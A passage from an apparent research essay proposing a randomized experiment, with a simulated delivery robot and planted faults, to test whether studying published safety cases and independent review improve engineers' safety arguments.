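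In a more closely related experiment, on argumentation, Silke Schworm and Alexander Renkl (2007) gave student teachers recorded examples of people arguing well. The student teachers' own skill in arguing improved when prompts asked them to explain how the arguments worked. Prompts about the topic under discussion did not have the same effect. An engineer could likewise read a safety case for a braking system and learn a lot about brakes without learning why the argument holds. However, Barbieri and colleagues found that prompts to explain mathematical examples reduced the benefit of studying them, so prompts don't help with every kind of material.

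These studies make it plausible that a good example would help someone writing a first safety case, especially if the example covers a similar system. They give less reason to expect that it would help an experienced engineer or someone working on an unfamiliar kind of system. The effect sizes don't apply directly to safety cases, because teachers choose examples they know to be correct and test students on problems with known answers. People writing safety cases can't be sure that a published example is correct, and they have no known answer to check their own argument against.

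### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could get around the lack of known answers by building a system with known faults. For example, they could simulate a delivery robot, prepare a file of designs, hazard analyses and test results, and plant ten faults in the file. The file might omit a hazard, report tests done mostly in dry weather, and include two documents that give different limits for the same requirement. A second version of the file would have only small faults, so that the robot was acceptably safe.

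Engineers with some safety training but little experience of safety cases would each receive one version at random and write a case that either supports or rejects using the robot. The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Everyone reads the same guidance. A random half also studies a complete safety case for a different kind of system, while the others spend the same time on more guidance.
2. Everyone writes a first draft. The researchers keep a copy before anyone comments on it.
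3. A random half of each group receives comments from an independent reviewer. Everyone then has the same amount of time to revise.
4. Three months later, everyone writes a safety case for another system, without an example or a reviewer.

The first drafts would show the effect of the example, and the revised drafts would show the effect of review. The cases written three months later would show whether either effect lasted. Anthropic's reports cannot be used to separate these effects because the same people wrote, discussed and revised the reports.

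At least two assessors would score each case without knowing which group its author was in. They would count the planted faults the author found and dealt with, count the conclusions that did not follow, and judge whether the author made the right decision about the robot. Using more than one assessor matters because the reviewers who searched published cases for fallacies often noticed different ones.

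The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. For a standard comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.48, as in mathematics, requires about 68 people in each group, or 136 in total. An effect of 0.25, as in writing, requires about 251 in each group, or 502 in total. The same people can serve for the comparisons of examples and of review, because the researchers assign the two separately. Recruiting 136 engineers for several days would be expensive but possible. Recruiting 502 would probably need the help of regulators or large companies.

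To test whether published criticism makes an example more useful, another group could read the example with a critical review, as readers of Anthropic's reports now can. Researchers could also try the materials cheaply on language models, although the results would show how models, not engineers, use examples.

The most important comparison would be between how convincing the cases are and how often the engineers who wrote them make the right decision. If engineers who read the example wrote clearer cases but approved the faulty robot just as often, they would have learned to write better without improving their judgement about safety. If they approved it more often, publishing such examples could do harm.
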